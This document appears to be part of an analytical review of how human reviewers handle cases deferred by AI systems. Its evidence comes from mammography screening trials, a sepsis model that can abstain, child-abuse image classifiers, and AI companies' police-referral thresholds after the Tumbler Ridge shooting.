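If reviewers miss positive cases because they are rare, deferral could help by making those cases more common in the queue. But Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that an uneven queue can also reduce accuracy. They asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Overall accuracy was 75% when the two types were equally common and about 65% when either made up 90% of the pictures. The extra errors were on the common type rather than the rare one. When most galaxies were smooth, participants classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared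 with 72% in the balanced set.

Participants probably expected a more even mix and began to doubt long runs of identical answers. The longer a run had lasted, the more often they were wrong when they broke it. Radiologists, however, know that cancer is rare. Reviewers may shift their answers towards the mix they expect, which would fit both results. If so, a moderator who expects many threats would flag too many jokes, and one used to finding none would miss threats.

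Operators often worry about *alarm fatigue*, in which people respond less to alerts because most of them are false. When false alarms make up more of a review queue, positive cases make up less of it, so the experiments on rare targets are the closest controlled evidence. But those experiments required an answer for every case, whereas a tired reviewer may dismiss alerts without looking. Radiologists' responses to alerts in German screening are a more direct test of that behavior.

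The evidence on workload is more limited. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment did not change across three blocks of 50 pictures, but 150 simple pictures are a light load compared with a moderator's full shift. The experiment also did not vary time pressure or queue length.

### Design choices and hidden test cases

The table sets out what these experiments suggest for the design of a review process and what they leave untested.

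| Design choice | Evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the reviewer that the AI deferred | More accurate on wildlife pictures; more misses than without AI in hospital cases | Whether clearer wording prevents the misses |
| Hide the AI's answer on deferred cases | Better on wildlife pictures; fewer false positives but no fewer misses in hospital cases | Queues where positive cases are rare |
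| Have the reviewer answer before seeing the AI's answer | Less deference to the AI, but no clear gain in accuracy | Deferred cases |
| Show a warning based on other models | 7.6 points better with planted errors | Errors that the models share |
| Tell reviewers what share of the queue is positive | None; suggested by the galaxy experiment | Whether it makes them miss more |
| Add known positive cases to the queue | Radiologists did not recognise the inserted cases | Whether this improves detection |

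Adding known positives is the most useful of these for setting thresholds, because it measures the reviewer's sensitivity under normal working conditions. Evans and colleagues suggest it as a routine audit. The result is imprecise when few positives are added, since missing 15 of 50 cancers is consistent with a true miss rate of 18% to 45%. Each radiologist read only about eight of the inserted mammograms, so the test measured the screening service rather than individual radiologists.

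The test cases should have model scores inside the review zone, since more obvious threats would make the reviewer look better than she is. Test cases should also be rare enough not to change her expectations. On the messaging platform, adding one known threat per 100 deferred messages would raise the share of threats in the queue from 4% to about 5%. At that rate, including 50 test cases would take 5,000 deferred messages. The software must also intercept her decision on a test case before she alerts a threat specialist. In the mammography experiment, radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report.

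## Prospective trials and field studies in hospitals and screening

Prospective studies run an AI on patients as they arrive, alongside the clinicians who would use it, and then follow the patients to see what the process missed. The clinicians know that their decisions matter and can change how they work in response to the AI. Three large studies in breast screening gave the AI progressively more to decide:

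- In MASAI, a Swedish trial, the AI decided whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram.
- In PRAIM, a German study, the AI labelled more than half of mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them.
- In AITIC, a Spanish trial, the AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Standard screening ran in parallel, so two radiologists read those mammograms anyway.

None of the three therefore measured what happens to women whose mammograms nobody reads.

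### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, include tumours that the AI and the radiologists both missed. For women past their last scheduled screening, MASAI counted cancers diagnosed within the following two years.

The number of interval cancers is only a rough measure of misses, because some were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 31.1%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers that followed tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography). It classified 17% as false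 negatives and 41% as true negatives, while the rest had shown minimal signs. Counting interval cancers also leaves out missed cancers that grow slowly enough for the next screening to find them.

In a randomised trial, cancers that were invisible at screening should be about equally common in both groups, so they don't favour either one, but they make a real difference harder to detect. If only 31% of interval cancers were visible at screening, halving the number of visible cancers missed would reduce interval cancers by only about 16%.

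### MASAI: one radiologist or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, set out what happened next:

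- With a score of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the mammogram without seeing the AI's marks.
- With a score of 8 or 9, one radiologist read it with the marks visible.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read it with the marks visible.

Radiologists also recalled the 1% of women with the highest risk for further tests, unless they saw an obvious false positive.

The table combines the final results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026).

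| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial tested for *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a set margin, in this case a 20% increase. AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, cites the 12% reduction in support of AI but acknowledges that it was not statistically significant.

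The 20% margin could allow an increase of much more than 20% in overlooked visible tumours. If the Swiss figure of 31% applied in Sweden, and these tumours accounted for all of an 18% rise in interval cancers, the number overlooked would rise by about 58%.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have produced similar numbers of cancers in the two groups, so most of the extra ones would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, but other tumours might never have caused harm, and both kinds of detection raise sensitivity.

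The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger or more advanced (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

A radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI decided no cases alone. The trial tested a way to allocate radiologists' attention. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings because most mammograms had only one reader, but this doesn't show that the low-scoring ones could safely go unread. The AI group had both a new reading rule and the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate their effects.

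Kristina Lång of the MASAI team told AuntMinnie, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team planned to run the AI on the control group's mammograms and compare low-risk and high-risk images across the groups. This could show whether one radiologist misses more cancers than two in images with low AI scores.

The saving in radiologists' time may be modest. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that reading screening mammograms took only 9% of the working days of Norway's breast radiologists in 2024, or 6.5 person-years. A 44% reduction in reading time would free about three full-time radiologists.

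### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

PRAIM tested a working version of the approach that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. As *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites screened 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. They kept Germany's usual double reading and consensus conference. The AI had two functions:

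- It tagged mammograms with low scores as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases.
- If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where to look and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

The AI gave no advice on mammograms with intermediate scores.

In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

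The safety net probably accounts for most of the extra cancers detected. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0.

These responses also provide some evidence about alarm fatigue. At least one alert in 11 pointed to a cancer, and radiologists changed their minds about nearly half. However, alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of women, so the study doesn't show how radiologists would respond to frequent alerts. It also doesn't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up, which will also provide the first data on interval cancers.

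#### Radiologists chose which cases to read with AI

Radiologists in PRAIM decided case by case whether to use the AI software, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The radiologists could already see the normal tag when they chose. Some read the mammograms tagged normal with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which let them enlarge all four views together and made it easier to share notes at the consensus conference.

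As a result, the AI group had more easy cases. The AI rated 59.4% of its mammograms normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. By the paper's calculation, a gap of about five percentage points in how often radiologists used the AI software could create a 13.6% difference in detection even if the AI had no effect.

The researchers replaced their original analysis with one that estimated each case's chance of being read with AI, based on the radiologists involved and whether the AI had rated the image normal. They gave the most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group. This adjustment had a large effect on the recall results. Before it, the AI group had a higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

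When the researchers simulated an AI with no effect, the method showed almost no difference in detection, as it should. But it can't correct for anything else that influenced the choice of program, such as a suspicious feature that a radiologist noticed before switching. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study and took part in its design and analysis.

#### What if nobody had read the normal images?

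In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, about one in 7,700. The researchers used these results to simulate a system that clears tagged mammograms without a reader. In the simulation, readings fell by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group.

For each cancer they found in the tagged mammograms, two radiologists would spend about 168 hours reading, at an average of 39 seconds per reading, and would recall about 94 women without cancer. Many people would still consider a missed cancer worse than that, so the low rate of misses is not enough to decide whether to leave these images unread.

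The AI may also have missed more than the 20 cancers, because radiologists may look less carefully at mammograms tagged normal. They read these in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms without a tag or alert. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had rated normal, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, they would have found 36 cancers among the AI group's normal-tagged mammograms instead of 20.

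Automation bias may explain the difference, but both groups sent about 5% of these mammograms to a consensus conference, which suggests that radiologists were not simply accepting the tags. Radiologists may have moved the more suspicious mammograms to their usual software. The numbers are also small enough that the difference could be due to chance. In both groups, the count leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

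### AITIC: clearing mammograms without a reader

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared two strategies in the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared every mammogram it scored from 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6%. It raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and recalls from 48 to 55.

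The increase in recalls exceeded the trial's non-inferiority limit. The limit was a relative increase of 5%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Recalls rose by 14.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%, so even the lower bound was above the limit. The paper's abstract states that the recall rate did not achieve non-inferiority, but Allegretto's news report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, states that it did.

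The strategy could still be worthwhile despite failing this test. It led to about 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers found, or roughly six false alarms for each additional cancer. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, as assumed earlier, the additional cancers found outweigh the false alarms. But the increase was larger for cancers that had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began (35%) than for invasive cancers (10.1%), and some of the cancers that had not spread might never have caused harm.

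The higher detection rate also does not show that clearing mammograms is harmless. The table shows which strategy found each cancer.

| | AI strategy found it | AI strategy missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reading found it | 174 | 24 |
| Standard reading missed it | 54 | Unknown |

Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were on mammograms the AI had cleared without a reader, and radiologists had read the other 13 with AI support. The AI strategy still found more cancers overall because its radiologists found 54 that standard reading had missed. A third strategy, in which radiologists read every mammogram with AI support, might have found some of the 11, but it would not have reduced the number of readings.

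ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) repeats a comparison more favorable to AI, in which the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The figure of 11 leaves out the 13 cancers that radiologists missed with AI support, so the comparable figures are 24 and 54. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, also states that the product is not approved for clearing images without a reader.

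Clearing was riskier with tomosynthesis. Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, although these made up less than half of the total. The workload figures imply about one known cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 cleared digital mammograms. The numbers are small, and tomosynthesis may have helped the standard readers find subtle cancers that they would have missed on an ordinary mammogram. Still, a hospital that uses both would have good reason to set a separate threshold for each.

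#### Cancers that both strategies missed

Applying both strategies to the same women makes the comparison more precise, because differences between groups of women can't affect it. But if the AI cleared a mammogram and both standard readers overlooked the cancer, the trial counted the miss against neither strategy. Even if such a cancer appears later as an interval cancer, researchers can't use it to compare the strategies, because every woman had both.

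The AI strategy's known miss rate of 24 in 252 cancers, or 9.5%, is a minimum because it excludes cancers that both strategies missed. If the two strategies missed cancers independently, they would have missed about seven of the same cancers (24 × 54 / 174). The true number is probably higher, because subtle tumours are hard for everyone to see. MASAI's AI group had about one interval cancer for every four cancers found at screening. The same ratio would give about 60 interval cancers in Córdoba, although many would not have been visible at screening.

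### How thresholds and disagreements change the results

Results from one screening programme do not transfer easily to another, because each operator decides how suspicious an image must look before the AI flags it. Each study in the table applied one AI to the same women at two thresholds. In Denmark and Western Australia, the AI replaced one of two radiologists in a replay of old records, and disagreements went to *arbitration*, in which another reader or a panel decides. The figures for both come from Sossavi and colleagues. The UK figures come from *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, in which the AI picked out mammograms for an additional check.

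| Place | Measure | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Women recalled | 3.36% | 2.71% |
| Denmark | Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.53 | 5.13 |
| Denmark | Increase in arbitrations | 78% | 38% |
| Western Australia | Increase in arbitrations | 305% | 113% |
| UK | Additional checks | 1,345 | 896 |
| UK | Additional recalls | 55 | 45 |
| UK | Additional cancers found | 11 | 10 |

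In Denmark, screening at the lower threshold found about 100 more cancers among 257,671 examinations and led to about 1,700 more recalls. In the UK study, finding one more cancer took 449 more checks.

The rule for settling disagreements also affects workload. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared two centres where AI replaced the second radiologist. Human readings fell by 50% at both, before counting the 8.7% of cases that the AI excluded, which would still need two human readers. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre and only 22% at the second. The first centre arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed about a recall, while the second arbitrated every recall, even when both readers agreed, so it already had many more arbitrations.

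Workload fell by less than these percentages. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, as the paper assumes, the first centre still saved 36% of its reading time and the second 44%.

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, most of them retrospective, with about 1.03 million examinations. When the AI sorted mammograms by risk, as in MASAI, recalls fell by 11% on average. Detection hardly changed, partly because the researchers had chosen thresholds to preserve the existing sensitivity. When the AI replaced one of two readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The 90% rise came from a study that recalled a woman if either the AI or the radiologist flagged her.

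The 11% fall in recalls is hard to reconcile with the live trials. MASAI was the only prospective study among the five in that group, and its early results showed about 5% more recalls with AI. In AITIC, which the meta-analysis did not include, recalls rose by 14.8%. One reason may be that a replay can count the recalls avoided when AI clears images, but not the new ones radiologists would make after seeing the AI's marks.

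Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed 26 studies. In the six that reported recalls for both methods, AI was associated with changes ranging from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. They argue that the result appears to depend on the threshold and the arbitration rule rather than on the algorithm, and they treat the workload saving as the operator's choice. This understates the role of the algorithm, since their review also cites a UK study in which three commercial systems behaved differently on the same cases.

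A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK programme where the manufacturer's threshold would have led to the recall of 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. In another UK study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system needed a new threshold when researchers moved from old mammograms to live ones.

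Ciurescu and colleagues trust the non-randomised studies less because those studies report larger gains in detection, with a pooled increase of 22% compared with 13% for the randomised and paired trials. This difference would arise if the groups differed in ways other than the use of AI. The concern about PRAIM's design is sound, but the difference is weak evidence for it because MASAI, the only randomised trial in the review, reported an increase of 29%, more than the non-randomised average. Larger randomised trials are under way in Norway, with 150,000 women, and the United States, with 400,000.

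### COMPOSER: a sepsis model that can abstain

The mammography systems gave every image a score, and the threshold determined what happened next. COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, can instead refuse to give a score when a patient is unlike those it learned from. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe how the model assesses each patient every hour:

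1. It condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a numerical summary designed to cope with missing values.
2. It uses conformal prediction to compare this summary with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the summary doesn't fit either set well enough, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and stops.
3. Otherwise, a neural network estimates the patient's risk of sepsis, and a high enough risk triggers an alert.

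Shashikumar and colleagues tested a sepsis model that can label unfamiliar cases indeterminate, which a review zone based on predicted probability can miss. They used records from 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units at two US hospital systems. The model labelled about 20% of hourly assessments indeterminate for patients without sepsis and about 8% for patients with it. Across the test groups, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had only indeterminate results during the period when the model should have warned of it.

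At the second hospital system, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care than a simpler neural network set to the same sensitivity. This reduction can't be attributed to abstention alone, because the simpler network also lacked the component that handles missing data. At the setting later used in practice, still only about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts in the emergency department were correct.

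When the model labels a patient indeterminate, it raises no alert, just as it would for a low-risk patient. It does not send the patient to a reviewer, because staff are already caring for everyone in the department. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how clinicians should treat the two groups differently. They suggest that some indeterminate results could prompt action, such as ordering a missing laboratory test, which would turn abstention into a form of deferral.

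#### Deaths before and after deployment

In December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, to alert nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the change with 1,152 from the five months after. It used earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients to forecast what would have happened without the alerts.

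| | Before | Forecast without alerts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients given the full recommended treatment | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Deaths were 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), which the paper equates to 22 lives saved. But the death rate fell by only 0.8 points from the earlier period, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The evidence on full treatment, which includes blood tests, fluids and prompt antibiotics, is stronger because the forecast treatment rate was almost the same as the earlier rate.

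Nurses closed only 5.9% of the alerts without a response, and for over half they said they would notify a doctor immediately. The pattern stayed the same for five months, but each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month, so alarm fatigue had little chance to develop. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. This may partly reflect how ill the patients were, because nurses were probably quicker to call a doctor about those who looked seriously unwell.

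The study had no comparison group from the same period. The hospitals also surveyed and trained nurses, gave them frequent feedback and adjusted the alerts before launch. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

The way the study identified sepsis may also have affected the result. Patients counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to do this for milder infections, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The number of sepsis patients per day rose by about 11% after the launch, but this could be seasonal, and patients were about as ill when sepsis began as before. The study also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary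 antibiotics.

Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study could not show that the model's ability to abstain was responsible, because every patient in the later period had the same model with the indeterminate label. To isolate the effect of abstention, hospitals would have to randomly assign patients to versions of the model with and without the label, then compare false alarms, delays in treatment and deaths.

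## Records of deployed safety classifiers and police referrals

AI companies screen their users' messages and images for child abuse and planned violence. Missing a real threat can lead to someone's death, while a false alarm can send police to an innocent person's home. A company rarely learns what happened to the users its system cleared, whereas a hospital can follow up with patients after a clear scan. Outsiders see only what the company publishes and what comes out after an arrest or an attack.

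### A classifier for child abuse images

Companies find known abuse images by *hash matching*, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of previously verified images. New images have no stored fingerprint, so companies need a classifier to find them. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using both hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation.

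In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released its own classifier with a model card, a document about a model's training, performance and limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that the developers of other such classifiers publish no model cards. OpenAI's classifier is free to approved organisations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects such reports. This requirement suits a process with only a lower threshold, in which the system either clears an image or sends it to a reviewer.

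Looking at abuse images harms reviewers, so a tool that flags fewer harmless images is valuable even if it catches no more abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate, based on images uploaded by users, that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from those figures (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

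Three companies tested the classifier early, and their results aren't comparable. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. The other 28% may include known abuse images as well as harmless ones, but the figure is still a good reason not to report people automatically. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the images. Only SafetyKit's result covers misses, with the classifier detecting 90% of the company's cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

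### Why live precision says little about misses

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. A company can measure it during normal operation because reviewers look at the flagged images anyway. Suppose an old tool flags 1,000 images, including 200 abusive ones, and a new tool flags 520, also including 200 abusive ones. Precision rises from 20% to 38%. Those figures are the same whether users uploaded 220 abusive images in total, in which case each tool caught 91% of them, or 800, in which case each caught only 25%.

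Comparing two tools on live uploads doesn't solve this problem, because both may miss the same images. Two tools can also find the same number of abusive images without finding the same ones. If the tools in the example each found 200 images but shared only 150, a company that switched would miss 50 that the old tool caught. Precision also rises when abuse is more common among the uploads, so a service that stores family photographs can't assume it would match fal's 72%.

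Measuring how many abuse images a classifier misses requires images already known to show abuse. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and evaluation. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate for these images was 38.7%, about 2.5 to 4 times the rates for the other groups. A single figure for precision in live use could not have shown this difference.

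The gap in ordinary use could be larger or smaller, because the past cases include only those that somebody found, and the card uses US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the disparity and should now investigate its causes. They also expect similar biases in rival classifiers, but nobody outside those companies can check. The first company to publish its misses therefore risks looking worse than competitors that publish nothing.

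### From an automatic flag to the police

Threats of violence need more interpretation than images. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out how a conversation can lead to a police referral:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff read it in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
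3. A more detailed investigation assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Each stage removes false alarms but can also lose real threats. If the classifier, the first reviewers and the investigators each pass on 90% of the real threats they receive, only about 73% reach the police. Testing the classifier alone would still give a figure of 90%, because it leaves out the threats lost at the two later stages.

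Users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but an appeal can't undo a police visit. NCMEC reviews child abuse reports before sending them to law enforcement. OpenAI describes no such intermediary for threats of violence, so its own staff make the last check before the police are involved.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

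In June 2025, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but contacted the police only after the attack.

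O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that the company had not referred the account to police because staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, she wrote, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said the company would refer the account under the new criteria if it were discovered today.

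The letter says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the attack. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the new criteria were in force before February, a fresh review of accounts banned under the old ones could have led to a referral in time.

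This case would count as a correct detection by the classifier, because the automated system flagged the account and reviewers then banned it. The error came at the referral stage, so a more sensitive classifier would not have helped. The ban also did not end Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account after her name became public.

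The word "imminent" is part of the difficulty. The attack came more than seven months after the flag, so reviewers could have been right in June that no attack was imminent and still have missed a dangerous person. The revised criteria no longer require a stated target or date, but they still use the word "imminent".

The new criteria would have caught this account, but that is also weak evidence that they are better, since a low enough threshold would catch any case known in advance. The number of harmless users they would send to the police matters too. OpenAI could estimate that number by applying the criteria to accounts it flagged in the past. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, lists a review of previously flagged accounts among the commitments that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered Canadian officials. But when BetaKit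 asked about Solomon's statement that the new standards would apply retroactively, the company did not specifically confirm it (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

### What the referral counts show

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported users to the police or other authorities more than 200 times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or type of threat. It also didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is about one referral per million users, or fewer. Such a low rate could reflect a high threshold, insensitive detection or the rarity of real threats.

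OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a Florida cyberstalking case, and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag, which puts his arrest around 20 June. The referral must therefore have come before the quarter it was meant to illustrate.

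His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection has some merit whether or not he is guilty. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation because a message can mean something different in context, and a police officer or judge needs that context too.

Anthropic has also contacted the police about users of its chatbot, Claude. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises two cases reported by the San Francisco Standard, Gizmodo and The Next Web. In one, a user claimed on a Friday afternoon in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him.

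Six weeks later, a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and a weapon, so almost any threshold would have led to a referral, and we can infer little from these cases about how Anthropic would treat someone like Van Rootselaar. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. If an attack is imminent, speed matters as much as the threshold, and in the San Francisco case more than three days passed between the message and the report.

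The cases also show why false alarms are hard to count. A reviewer can usually tell whether an image shows abuse, but if police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. An arrest doesn't prove intent to attack either, because a threat can be a crime even if the person had no plan to carry it out.

### Arguments over the referral threshold

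David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argued after the shooting that companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, and called for a national minimum for all of them. Global News reported that Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, argues that proposals to restrict young people's access to chatbots would not specify what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

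Another reason to set a low threshold is that a missed attack does far more harm than a needless police visit. If a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 needless visits, and a referral always prevents the attack, the cost formula puts the threshold at about a 0.1% chance that the person will carry one out. Near that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 people referred would be harmless. But police can't prevent every attack they hear about. If they prevented one in ten, the threshold would rise to about 1%, because a referral would then do a tenth as much good.

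An unnecessary police visit can be dangerous, especially if armed officers arrive expecting a gunman. The user may also be in a mental-health crisis, or live in a country where the police mistreat people. A company with users around the world would therefore have reason to set different referral thresholds in different countries.

Privacy is a separate objection. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness about companies' practices instead of more reports to the police. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in an earlier blog post that it scanned conversations and might report threats. Scanning reduces every user's privacy, including that of the great majority who are never flagged, so a formula that adds up costs case by case leaves this loss out.

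Surveillance may also drive away people who need help. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary for violent thoughts may stop if what they write can lead to an arrest. They would then get no encouragement to contact a crisis line, and the company would lose its chance to notice a real danger. None of the companies' figures show how often this happens. If it is common, a lower threshold could lead to more missed attacks.

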